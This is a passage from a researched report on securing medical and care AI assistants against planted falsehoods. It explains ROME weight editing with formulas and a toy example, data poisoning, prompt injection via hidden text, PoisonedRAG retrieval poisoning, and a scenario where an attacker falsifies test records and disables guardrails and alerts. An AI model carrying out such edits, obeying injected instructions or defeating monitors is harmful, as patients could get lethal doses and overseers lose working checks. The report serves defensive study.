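# Security architectures for generative AI in medicine, logistics and social care

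## What these security designs protect, and against what

Hospitals, parcel carriers and social care services use language models to answer staff questions, deal with customers and draft records. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. The biggest models have up to a trillion parameters, according to *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. These parameters, also called weights, are numbers fixed during training that determine the model's outputs. A person can't look up a fact in a single weight and correct it.

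A security architecture is the arrangement of data stores, checks, keys and permissions around the model. It is meant to keep the model's answers correct even when someone is trying to make them wrong. One difficult case is a single false fact planted deliberately in a system that otherwise works well.

### Where a wrong dose could get in

Suppose a junior doctor asks a hospital's AI assistant for an adult's maximum daily dose of paracetamol. The usual answer is 4 grams, but an attacker wants the assistant to say 8.

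*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) describes a typical design for an assistant that answers doctors' questions. A web application passes the question to an orchestrator, the software that plans the steps and calls other tools. The orchestrator can pull the patient's record from the hospital's systems and search a clinical knowledge base. It sends the question and whatever it found to the model, and the answer goes back to the doctor. Fetching documents from a store and giving them to the model with the user's question is called retrieval. It lets the model base its answer on the hospital's current drug list as well as on what it learned in training.

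The 8 grams could enter the model long before the doctor types anything. Developers collect much of their training data automatically from public websites, and Alt and colleagues warn that an attacker can alter a page around the time of the download or put up new pages for the crawler to find. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with write access to where a developer, a vendor or the hospital stores that file can change it directly. Vendors also send out new versions of the file. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a model into 32 stages and lists updates separately from first delivery because they spread automatically, often with nobody reviewing them.

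Inside the hospital, an attacker could change the drug list used for retrieval without touching the model. An intruder on the machine running the model could load a different model, or overwrite a correct figure in the orchestrator's working memory between two steps. Someone who intercepts the connection between the doctor's browser and the web application could change the model's output in transit, and someone who controls the filter that screens answers could switch it off.

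Batzolis and colleagues also point out that developers train on feedback that operators collect from users, so planted feedback can later become training data.

### Three protections, and why to keep them apart

One answer is a trusted knowledge store, a vetted, access-controlled collection kept outside the model. It may hold ordinary documents or be a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked triples such as "paracetamol, treats, fever". If the 4-gram limit is in the store and the assistant has to answer from it, a false figure in the model's weights should matter less.

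Verified updates protect the model itself, using hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. A digital signature shows that the holder of a given key approved a file with a given hash. An update is authenticated if the hospital checks its signature and origin before accepting it, and validated if somebody has tested and approved the new version's behaviour, such as whether it still gives the correct answer of "4 grams". If an intruder alters the model before the vendor signs it, the altered model will pass the hospital's authentication checks even if it gives wrong answers.

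A file that was correct on arrival may not be the file in use. Attestation addresses this with signed evidence, often produced by hardware, of which software and model are loaded on a machine. If a bad version still gets through, the remedy is to roll back to an earlier version known to be good.

The remaining protection is an output monitor, a separate component that checks the model's answers before anyone sees or acts on them. A crude monitor could compare every dose with a table of maximum doses and hold back any answer that exceeds the limit. Output monitoring is one kind of runtime check, which is any test of the system's inputs, outputs, actions or loaded files while it is running.

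Batzolis and colleagues describe a scenario that shows why these protections should not share a control point. An attacker gets into the automated pipeline that builds and deploys models, introduces a poisoned model and tampers with the test records so that the model appears to have passed. The attacker then disables the guardrails that would have caught odd answers and silences the alerts that would have warned the defenders. The scenario comes from analysis rather than a recorded incident, but it involves no unusual techniques. If a hospital ran its store, its updates and its monitor from one administrator account, an attacker who took over that account could defeat all three protections.

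Shared data can cause the same problem as shared accounts. If the monitor checks doses against the same list that retrieval uses, one false entry corrupts both the answer and the check.

Some organisations already build along these lines. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners about how they come to trust software that includes generative AI. Some judged the system by its results in use, some by staged testing, and some accepted a statistical margin of error. Others followed what the paper calls containment-based trust, which treats the model as untrusted and trusts the architecture around it. The head of a national government's digital platform did not allow the model to receive real personal data. A telecoms architect wanted the AI that generates output and the AI that guards it to be built separately, for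 the same reason that programmers should not be the only testers of their own code: "Otherwise you test what you implemented and not what you should." An architect in defence surveillance kept the facts in a fixed data layer and left the model to interpret and phrase them, which is close to using a trusted store.

The defence architect also described an internal test in which a hidden instruction got his system to talk about puppies instead of ships. The only fix he could offer was a full reset, which meant losing everything the system had learned.

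Containment is expensive. Bosch and colleagues list duplicate models, segregated data and extra infrastructure among its costs, and note that organisations with lower security needs use less of it. None of the eighteen interviewees worked for a hospital or a care service, and interviews can show that people build systems this way but not that doing so stops attacks. Official advice is similar, though. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), which the French cybersecurity agency wrote with its German counterpart, recommends limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions.

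### Four kinds of attack and one kind of accident

"8 grams" looks the same on the screen whatever caused it. The possible causes differ in what an attacker would need and in which protections might work against them.

| Cause of the wrong dose | What has changed | What an attacker needs | Most direct protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted edit | A small part of the weights | Write access to the model file, or a victim who downloads an altered copy | Verified updates |
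| Data poisoning | The training data and, through them, the weights | A way into the data, a training run still to come, weak filtering | Testing before release |
| False entry in the store | A document or fact that the system consults | Write access to the store or to a source it copies | Access control on the store |
| Prompt injection | The text that reaches the model with the question | An account, a device, a key, or a document the system will fetch | Limited permissions, output monitor |
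| Ordinary error | Nothing | No attacker | Trusted store, output monitor |

A targeted edit is a deliberate change to a model's weights that alters one fact or behaviour and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The attacker finds the weights that matter for the fact and adjusts them, or trains a second network to predict the adjustment. *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares this with full fine-tuning, the ordinary way of adapting a model, which takes thousands of examples and changes every weight. Most editing methods need only one example. Changing ten facts in a model of seven billion parameters took almost 170 seconds with one method and less than 7 with another, not counting the time to train the second network. Free software libraries automate most of the process.

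In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker needs neither the original training data nor a full retraining to plant false facts in a model. Using ROME, a well-known editing method, they got three open models to give the planted answer 87 to 99 per cent of the time, even when the question was reworded. The edits barely changed general ability. One model averaged 61.1 per cent on a yes-or-no knowledge test after false facts were edited in, compared with 62.2 before, so a hospital that reran only a broad exam would not notice the change.

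On control questions, whose answers ROME should have left unchanged, the three models kept their old answers only 41 to 50 per cent of the time. Checking control questions might therefore help detect ROME edits, but it would have missed the edits made with WISE, a method that keeps the new fact in a cache beside the model. WISE succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time and changed none of the control answers.

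Data poisoning means planting false material in training data so that the trained model repeats it. The attacker needs less access but more patience, because they never touch the model, cannot control what else goes into the training, and have to wait for somebody to run the training. Poisoned behaviour can also stay dormant until a particular moment or phrase triggers it. Alt and colleagues note that this makes it hard to test for.

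Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in text the model reads to divert it from its task, without changing its weights. The attacker may type the instructions in directly, and Nagaraja and Bahsi list five ways to get the access needed: stolen login details, an infected device, a stolen access key, interception of the connection, or being a legitimate user with bad intentions. The instructions can also be placed in a document. Alt and colleagues give the example of white text on a white web page, which visitors can't see but the model processes. A false dose in the drug list differs from prompt injection because it contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands would let it through.

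The weakness behind prompt injection may be permanent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning something with legitimate powers that an outsider can misuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's author advising readers to reduce the risk and impact, and to reconsider using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

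Batzolis and colleagues sort attackers by their access. Outsiders work through public data or a compromised supplier, which suits poisoning. Insiders, and intermediaries such as the platforms that host models for download, can reach the model file and so are well placed to edit it. End users already have valid access to the system, so blocking their attacks requires input checks, output filters and tight permissions.

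Nagaraja and Bahsi tried to put numbers on the routes, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a scale from 0 to 10 that security teams apply to software flaws. For each step of an attack they found a comparable published flaw and borrowed its exploitability,

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where the factors stand for how close the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it requires (PR) and whether a legitimate user has to do something (UI). Where several ways in existed they took the easiest, and where one step had to follow another they let the harder step set the score. They then added a fixed 3.60 for the harm of interfering with medical care and rounded up. Prompt injection came out at 3.89 + 3.60, or 7.5. So did model tampering, which in their scheme includes both poisoning and outright replacement of the model. Interception of the web session came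 to 2.22 + 3.60, or 5.9.

The tie at 7.5 does not mean that the two attacks are equally likely. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute it to their own assumptions, chiefly that attackers can reach the system over a network and that it has no defences yet. Nobody attacked a working assistant to obtain the figures. The method is also limited as a way to judge separated protections, because a second, independent barrier is useful mostly when the first fails, and the scores do not account for that case. Securing every way into the prompt channel lowered the injection score from 7.5 to 5.3, but adding a human approval step left it at 5.3 because only the harder stage counts. Alerts and audits do not lower the score either, since they do not make a single successful attack any harder.

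Models make mistakes even without an attacker. Many have a random component, so the same question can get different answers. Asking twice may expose a chance error, but it will probably not expose an attacker's edit, which tends to persist when the question is reworded. A consistent mistake caused by bad training text would look just like an edit. Youssef and colleagues think this helps the attacker, because a user who notices something wrong will blame a poor model and not suspect tampering.

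Many of the people affected will not notice anything. Alt and colleagues describe automation bias, in which fluent output leads users to trust answers too much and adopt them without scrutiny. Youssef and colleagues rate "indirect users" as the most exposed group. These people receive a model's output through somebody else and may not know that a model was involved. The rating is a judgement, not a measurement, but it fits medicine, logistics and social care fairly well. A patient takes tablets without having seen what the doctor asked the model, a driver follows the handling instructions that came with the load, and a family may live with a decision based on a case summary they have never read.

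## How a false medical fact is edited into a language model

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) established targeted edits as a threat in medicine with *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024. They planted false biomedical statements in the weights of four freely downloadable models and tested what the models then wrote. In their first example, an edited assistant doubles the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US), and a patient who follows the advice risks liver damage. In another, the assistant calls aspirin safe for all children, although in a child who has had flu or chickenpox it can lead to Reye's syndrome, which is rare but can be fatal. In a commercial example, the assistant presents beta-blockers as the main treatment for high blood pressure, against medical guidelines.

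Han and colleagues expected hospitals to choose open models because privacy requirements make it hard to send patient data to an outside company. A hospital would download a model from a public repository, adapt it on its own machines and perhaps upload the result for other groups to use. Anyone who handled the model along the way could pass on an altered copy.

### Where the maximum dose sits in the weights

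A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function σ between them. If h is the vector that enters the MLP, the two matrices compute

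k = σ(W₁h)

v = W₂k

Researchers call k the key and v the value. If k represents "paracetamol", v carries the information this layer adds about paracetamol, which may include the drug's maximum dose. The key-value description is only an approximation of a network that nobody designed as a table of facts, but it works well enough to support editing.

Much of the evidence about where language models store facts comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every internal vector while it produced "Seattle". They then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually destroyed the answer. With the noise still in place, they restored individual vectors to their recorded values to see which ones brought "Seattle"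 back.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the MLP's contribution in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. An attacker who wants to change a model's answers about paracetamol therefore has good reason to start with the middle-layer MLPs.

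### Overwriting one value

Meng and colleagues built the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) on this finding, and Han and colleagues used the same kind of update. To find the key for the subject, the attacker runs the subject's name through the model after a number of random opening phrases and averages the resulting keys, so that the edit will work in different contexts. The attacker then searches for a new value, v*, by adjusting the old one in small steps until the model produces the false answer. A penalty in this search keeps the model's general description of the subject from drifting, so that the model still describes paracetamol as a painkiller.

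Up to this point the weights have not changed. The last step rewrites the second matrix, here just W:

W* = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The first bracket is the difference between the value the attacker wants and the value the layer currently returns. The second is a direction that singles out the edited key, and the divisor scales the change so that W*k equals v* exactly. Multiplying a column of numbers by a row gives a matrix of rank one, which explains the method's name.

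The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer handles in ordinary use. Its inverse turns the update away from directions that many keys share, which limits the damage to other facts. An attacker has to estimate C from many keys, and Meng and colleagues used 100,000 from Wikipedia text. Han and colleagues print C as kkᵀ for one key, but if the key has more than one component, that matrix has no inverse and the formula would fail.

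A toy version with two components shows what the update does. Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix. The key for paracetamol is (1, 0), and the key for an unrelated drug is (0, 1). The unedited W returns each key unchanged, so the paracetamol key gives (1, 0), which stands for "4 grams". The attacker wants the paracetamol key to give (0, 2), which stands for "8 grams".

The gap is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). Since C is the identity, C⁻¹k is just (1, 0) and the divisor is 1. The update is therefore a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), and adding it to W gives

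W* = rows (0, 0) and (2, 1)

For the paracetamol key (1, 0), W* returns (0, 2), as the attacker wanted. For the unrelated key (0, 1), it still returns (0, 1). This precision makes the edit hard to notice, because questions about the unrelated drug get the same answers as before.

The edit also changes the output for keys that partly overlap with the target's key. Suppose a related painkiller has the key (0.6, 0.8). The original matrix returned (0.6, 0.8), and the edited one returns (0, 2). With C as the identity, the output for such a key shifts by the gap times the key's overlap with (1, 0), which is 0.6 here. Facts whose keys are closest to the target's therefore change the most. Real keys have thousands of components, so unrelated facts can much more easily have almost no overlap.

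Han and colleagues report changing 1.1 per cent of the model's weights by rewriting one matrix in one layer. Meng and colleagues made an edit of this type to GPT-2 XL in about two seconds on one graphics processor. Youssef and colleagues add that the edited model has the same number of parameters and the same response time as before, so the change can't be detected from the file's size or the model's speed.

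### Results in four models

For their main test, Han and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 1,025 biomedical statements on 928 topics, each with a true ending and a false one. One statement said that insulin treats hyperglycaemia (high blood sugar), and its false version said hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar). From these they made 5,125 test prompts, which included rewordings, questions about related matters and questions that the edit should not affect. A doctor with twelve years' experience checked 50 entries and found 47 consistent with the intended falsehood, two nearly consistent and one inconsistent.

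The four models were GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Meditron-7B, a version of Llama-2 adapted to medicine. After the edits, the true endings became less probable and the false ones much more probable, including when the question was reworded. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change.

The preprint, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2023), gives exact figures for GPT-J on an earlier set of 1,038 facts. Before the edits, GPT-J assigned a higher probability to the false ending than to the true one in 2.4 per cent of cases; afterwards it did so in 99.7 per cent. For reworded prompts, the share rose from 3.9 to 95.0 per cent. Perplexity was 7.82 both before and after the edits.

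The false claims also appeared in free text. Han and colleagues edited GPT-J to treat nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a remedy for high blood sugar, and the model then repeated the claim in response to quite different prompts. After an edit that made aspirin a cancer treatment, the model used words such as "gene" and "chemotherapy" more often in text about aspirin. In long conversations, the false answers persisted after a series of unrelated questions, as expected, since the edit changes the model's weights. Starting a new chat session therefore doesn't remove the edit, although it does clear a prompt injection from the model's context.

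Han and colleagues compared the rank-one update with fine-tuning a single layer on the same false statements. After the rank-one update, the model gave the false answer more reliably, including to reworded and related questions, and its other answers changed less. They call fine-tuning a stand-in for data poisoning, though an attacker who poisons training data does not control the training so directly.

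Their best-known result uses questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They removed the questions that needed calculation, wrote 1,048 false statements related to the rest, and used these statements to edit Llama-3 8B. The edited model gave a different answer from the original on 36.0 per cent of the questions. Both versions always picked the most probable next token, so random variation does not explain the difference.

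But the 36.0 per cent covers every answer that changed, and some may have moved from one wrong option to another, or even from wrong to right. It also matters whether Han and colleagues put all 1,048 statements into one copy of the model. Youssef and colleagues cite work in which a long run of ROME edits made a model forget earlier edits and eventually become useless. If all the edits went into one copy, part of the 36.0 per cent could be general damage, which would make the result weaker evidence for a stealthy attack on one fact.

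### Success rates when the model answers freely

Editing methods get near-perfect scores partly because of how researchers score them. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) examines the usual procedure. Testers give the model the correct beginning of the target answer at every step, so an early mistake cannot affect the rest of the output. They then cut the output to the length of the target and give credit for partial matches. If the target were "8 grams", an output of "4 grams" could get half the credit.

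Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and stop on their own, and had another language model judge the answers. In this test, ROME's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 98.7 to 69.1 per cent on real quiz questions, and from 86.5 to 57.0 per cent when the questions were reworded. The cache-based method WISE dropped from 91.0 to 12.1 per cent, mainly because the models added wrong material after the right answer. The almost perfect success that Mao and colleagues report for WISE may partly reflect a lenient test.

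These edits corrected wrong answers, but the same method can also insert false ones. A success rate of 69 per cent is poor for a maintainer who needs every correction to work. It is less of an obstacle for an attacker, who needs only one falsehood and can test the edit privately, then publish only a copy of the model in which it worked.

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues tested whether false claims could be edited into language models. They separated common-sense claims, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", from specialist claims with rare terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". The specialist claims covered medicine and four other sciences. They counted an answer as a success if its meaning matched the planted claim.

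With ROME on Llama3-8b, 90 per cent of common-sense edits and 52 per cent of specialist ones worked on the original question. Chen and colleagues conclude that specialist falsehoods tend to be harder to plant, although ROME planted them slightly more often than common-sense ones in two of the five models, Alpaca and Vicuna. The difference is much clearer when the question uses another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines". On Llama3-8b, 72 per cent of common-sense falsehoods carried over to such questions, compared with 29 per cent of specialist ones, and all the other models showed the same pattern. A false claim planted about an obscure drug might therefore appear when a question uses the drug's generic name but not when it uses the brand name.

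### From a false fact to a false conclusion

Doctors usually need a dose limit to work out something else, such as how many 500-milligram tablets a patient can take in a day. To answer that, the model must recall the limit and divide it by the tablet size. The answer is 8 tablets with the true limit and 16 with the planted one.

EditRisk-Bench, a benchmark published by Mao and colleagues in May 2026, includes 3,000 general-knowledge questions whose answers depend on a chain of two to four links, one of which is a planted fact. After ROME edits, Llama3-8B recalled the planted facts 100 per cent of the time, up from 23.7 per cent before, but its final answers agreed with the falsehood in only 21.0 per cent of cases, up from 15.6. That count is generous, because an item scored as a success if the model gave the false answer to any one of several rewordings of the question. The rate rose from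 21.5 to 24.3 per cent for Mistral-7B and from 16.7 to 18.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

Han and colleagues measured how closely an edited model's free text resembled the false statement, and concluded that the model can reason about its false fact. But a text can stay on the topic of a falsehood without drawing correct inferences from it. Results from Mao and colleagues suggest that weight edits in small models mostly change what the model recalls and have much less effect on what it infers.

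WISE and methods that place the false fact in the prompt did better, with WISE reaching 47.9 per cent on Llama3-8B. Edits that resembled plausible changes in the world, such as a new office-holder, produced the intended final answer more often than edits that inserted facts that had never been true. This could matter in medicine, where guidelines change and a revised dose limit is easy to believe, but Mao and colleagues did not test such edits.

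ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. An edited model may therefore give 8 grams as the limit for paracetamol and still name paracetamol when asked which painkiller has a limit of 4 grams. Such contradictions could help an investigator, but a doctor who asks only one question would not see them.

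An edit that barely spreads into the model's reasoning can still do harm, because a doctor who asks for the limit itself relies only on the direct answer. The direct answer can also be a misleading guide to the model's later decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used false training documents rather than weight edits and found that misinformation about some facts shifted a model's choices in a game even though it still answered questions about those facts correctly.

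### Why standard benchmarks miss an edit

An average over many questions hides a change in one of them. Perplexity is the clearest example. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Take a text of a million tokens in which the edit affects just one, cutting its probability from 0.5 to 0.0001. The average log-probability falls by log(5,000) / 1,000,000, or about 0.0000085, and a perplexity of 7.82 becomes 7.82007. Rounded to two decimals, as in Han and colleagues' preprint, nothing has happened.

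Exams have the same weakness. If one question in a thousand concerns the maximum dose of paracetamol, getting it wrong costs 0.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues ran Llama3-8b through four common tests after single ROME edits of different kinds and averaged each result over five edits:

| Test (accuracy, %) | No edit | False fact | Biased sentence | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no knowledge (BoolQ) | 62.40 | 61.12 | 61.96 | 59.92 |
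| Open knowledge questions (NaturalQuestions) | 35.81 | 35.24 | 35.88 | 35.88 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 99.60 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 99.44 |
| Inference between sentences (NLI) | 85.00 | 84.96 | 85.36 | 84.80 |

The largest drop followed an edit that corrected an error. A hospital that rejected models for small losses on such tests would have rejected the corrected model before the sabotaged one.

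Mao and colleagues ran the same four tests and also found little change. But their figures for biased edits match those of Chen and colleagues to two decimal places, so the two sets of results are probably not fully independent.

An edit can still damage answers that these tests do not check. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to plant a single sexist sentence in Llama3-8b, such as one stating that the person who is bad at mathematics is female, the share of biased answers to other questions about gender rose from 63.8 to 86.4 per cent. On questions about race, which the sentence did not mention, it rose from 29.6 to 51.1 per cent. Real models separate an edited fact from other facts less cleanly than the toy matrix does.

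The choice of control questions also matters. Meng and colleagues warn that randomly chosen facts are a poor gauge of harm because most are only distantly related to the edited fact. They therefore asked about closely related facts, such as the Louvre when an edit moved the Eiffel Tower out of Paris. GPT-J rated the true answer as more likely than the planted one on 83.0 per cent of these questions before editing and on 78.9 per cent after a ROME edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced the figure to 10.3 per cent, a drop that a tester would easily notice.

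Yang and colleagues saw few side effects from single edits, but they used randomly chosen control questions, which Meng and colleagues consider an insensitive test. Mao and colleagues found far more side effects, and fewer than half of the control answers remained intact on Llama3-8B. Their control questions may have been closer to the edited facts, or their edits may have been less precise. Either way, to find an edit, a hospital has to ask the model about the altered fact or a closely related one, and it does not know which of thousands of drugs and doses the attacker chose.

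### Small models, invented facts and an attacker with write access

Researchers made all the weight edits described here in open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many models in use are far larger. Han and colleagues state that their results might not apply to larger models or other designs. EditRisk-Bench includes GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and both readily adopted false facts, but Mao and colleagues tested those two with methods that change the prompt, not the weights, so the results are closer to evidence about prompt injection.

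The test facts are artificial too. A language model wrote most of them, and many have a one-word answer with an obvious opposite, which makes scoring easy but makes clinical practice look simpler than it is. It is also unclear how well the results apply to doses. Meng and colleagues say that they did not investigate numerical knowledge, and the averages in Han and colleagues' article combine facts of every kind. The doubled paracetamol limit is a plausible target, but the overall success rate does not show how often edits to doses succeed.

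An edit can also damage the model enough that a routine test would catch it. Youssef and colleagues discuss the objection that editing ruins models, and cite cases in which a single ROME edit sharply increased perplexity. They reply that researchers traced the problem to details of the original ROME code and fixed it, so a competent attacker can avoid it.

Another objection is that few people use open models, because most rely on services such as ChatGPT, whose owners control the weights. This matters less in medicine if Han and colleagues are right that hospitals will choose models they can run themselves for privacy. Youssef and colleagues add that an employee with access to the weights could edit a closed model. To the argument that editing adds nothing new because unedited models already spread misinformation, they reply that existing checks look for systematic patterns of error, and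 a single planted fact may not form one.

Write access is still the attacker's main obstacle, since they must reach the stored file or persuade somebody to install an altered copy. Han and colleagues suggest comparing hashes and keeping a permanent record of every update, but they acknowledge that nobody has validated these measures extensively in large deployments.

None of these studies documents an attack on a working medical system. Chen and colleagues write that they "anticipate" that people have already used editing to put harmful content into open models, but they name no case, and the malicious uses that Youssef and colleagues list are all research demonstrations. The experiments show that somebody with access can carry out the attack with few resources, but they don't estimate how often this happens. An edit that passes ordinary tests could also go unreported.

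In most of the experiments, the model also answered from its weights alone. A hospital assistant that fetches a drug list before it answers would have the correct limit in its input. Han and colleagues warn that an edited model might still steer users to wrong information in such a system, and that busy clinicians may not check the answer against the guideline. They describe this as a scenario and report no experiment on it.

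## A public health assistant that answers from vetted records

One defense against an attacker who plants falsehoods in a model's weights is to stop relying on the model for facts. *A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a system at the University of South Carolina that takes this approach. The gateway, a prototype already online, helps residents of the state find maternal and child health resources. It searches a small collection of reviewed records, and a language model writes the answer from the results.

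The gateway has four layers. The interface is a web page with a chat box. The application layer receives each question, applies the safety rules and assembles the reply. The AI layer has a search service and OpenAI's GPT-4o, both running on Microsoft's cloud. The data layer holds the records and the operational data used for monitoring. Because the layers are separate, the developers can change a safety rule or the logging without changing the model.

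The collection contains 269 public resource records and 51 medical terms. Each record has a title, a web address, a source organisation and details such as its intended audience, its languages and the reviewers' comments. The Institute for Families in Society compiled the list, and reviewers examined each item with advice from subject experts.

### One question from entry to answer

Suppose a new mother asks where she can get breastfeeding help in Spanish. Her browser sends the question to the application layer, which uses an anonymous session identifier so that she can ask follow-up questions without an account. The gateway checks whether the question is about maternal and child health, and would redirect her if it were about something unrelated, such as car insurance. It also looks for signs of an emergency, which should trigger a fixed message.

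Her question passes both checks, so the search service looks for the closest records. GPT-4o receives them with the question and writes a reply that must identify the resources it used. If the search finds nothing relevant, the gateway returns a standard fallback instead. Before the reply goes out, further checks are meant to keep it free of diagnosis, treatment advice and doses, and to make sure the gateway doesn't present itself as a health professional. The mother gets links with their sources. An audit log records system events, safety decisions and performance measures.

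If she had asked for the maximum dose of paracetamol, the gateway should have declined and sent her to a professional. This narrow scope may be its best protection, since a false dose planted in its records does little harm if the system never gives doses. A hospital assistant can't avoid the problem this way. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, rate looking up guidelines as an intermediate-risk use and medication dosing as a higher-risk one that needs stronger evidence before anyone adopts it.

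The emergency check is less separate from the model than the layered design implies, because it currently consists of instructions to the model and a predefined response policy. If the model were altered or diverted by prompt injection, it could get both the answer and the emergency message wrong. Ordinary code that screened the question before the model received it would avoid this weakness, although it might miss an emergency described in unusual words.

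Torkian and Zhou call the audit logs, which sit on the local machine, the main unprotected part of the prototype. Users may type in private health details despite a warning not to, and the prototype has no redaction, no limit on how long it keeps the logs and no formal policy on who may read them. The logs would be poor evidence after an attack if the intruder could edit them.

The evaluation covered five scenarios: a request for a resource, an off-topic question, an emergency, a conversation of several turns, and logging. Each had a pass criterion, and Torkian and Zhou record all five as "Met". They don't give an error rate or the number of questions behind each result, so the results show that the functions exist but not how often they fail. They report no attacks on the system, and they state that the exercise did not assess clinical safety, factual accuracy, retrieval quality or outcomes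 for users.

### Who can change a record, and who notices

The public can only read from the gateway. Curators work outside the application, using the institution's credentials for the cloud service. The prototype has no separate roles for supplying, reviewing and administering records, so someone who stole one set of credentials might be able to add a false record and approve it.

Automatic feeds need the same controls as human editors. In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) studied a medical application that writes reports, and assumed that an attacker could reach its knowledge base as an insider or through a compromised pipeline that loads new content.

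Review before entry usually starts with the source. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, a paper in *Nature Medicine*, classifies parts of a large training collection as stable or vulnerable, depending on whether people vet the content. PubMed is classed as stable because of peer review, and general web pages as vulnerable. Wikipedia is also classed as stable because volunteers police it, although, according to the supplement, vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia documents. A curator therefore still has to read material copied from a reputable source. The gateway's records also point to outside web pages, which can change after the review.

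Provenance, the record of where an entry came from, helps a user or an investigator trace a claim. Torkian and Zhou stress that it doesn't guarantee the claim is correct. They don't mention version history, which would show who changed an entry and when, and let a curator restore the earlier text. A hash taken when a reviewer approves a record would expose any later change that bypassed review.

None of this catches guidance that was right when it entered the store but has since gone out of date. Torkian and Zhou leave formal inclusion criteria, periodic rechecking and a procedure for withdrawing records to future work. Patil and colleagues argue more generally that hospitals must validate that retrieval finds the right sources, that the sources are current and that the model cites them faithfully.

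### Planting a false document

An attacker who gets a document into the store still needs the search to find it. In the systems that Zou and colleagues attacked, one encoder turns the question Q into a vector, and another does the same for every text T in the store. The search ranks the texts by a similarity score, usually

s(Q, T) = f(Q) · g(T)

where f and g are the two encoders, and passes the highest-scoring texts to the model, five of them in most tests. The score measures relevance. A page that gives 8 grams as the limit for paracetamol is as relevant to the doctor's question as a page that gives 4.

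PoisonedRAG, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, describes an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using retrieved text. A planted text must be similar enough to the question for the search to return it, and it must lead the model to the attacker's false answer. Zou and colleagues divided the text into one part for each requirement and had a language model write the misleading part. They assumed that the attacker could add texts to the store but could not read it or query the model that answered.

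For each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a public question set, the researchers added five false texts to a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the planted answer 97 per cent of the time. On two other question sets with larger stores, the figures were 99 and 91 per cent. A hand check of the Natural Questions answers gave similar results. Plain false statements worked better than prompt injection, in which the planted texts contained a command to give the false answer. That method succeeded 62 per cent of the time on Natural Questions.

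These conditions suit the attacker. Nearly all the planted texts reached the model, filling almost all five places and leaving little room for a true one. Five new entries about one drug would be easier to spot among 269 reviewed records than among millions of web texts. But an attacker may not need five, since *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes attacks that work with a single planted text per question. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several studies in which corrupted medical sources misled a system's clinical reasoning.

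### What current defences let through

The most detailed recent comparison of defences is by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*. They mixed three ways of writing planted texts, so that the false documents did not all look alike, and tested five defences:

- RobustRAG processes each retrieved text separately and combines the results, which works best when most of the texts are clean.
- InstructRAG has the model explain which texts support its answer.
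- Astute RAG compares the texts with what the model already knows.
- TrustRAG removes clusters of suspiciously similar texts and then makes the same comparison.
- ShieldRAG, their own design, drafts an answer from each text and runs a new search for each draft, leaving out the texts behind the drafts. The model then weighs the new evidence against its own knowledge.

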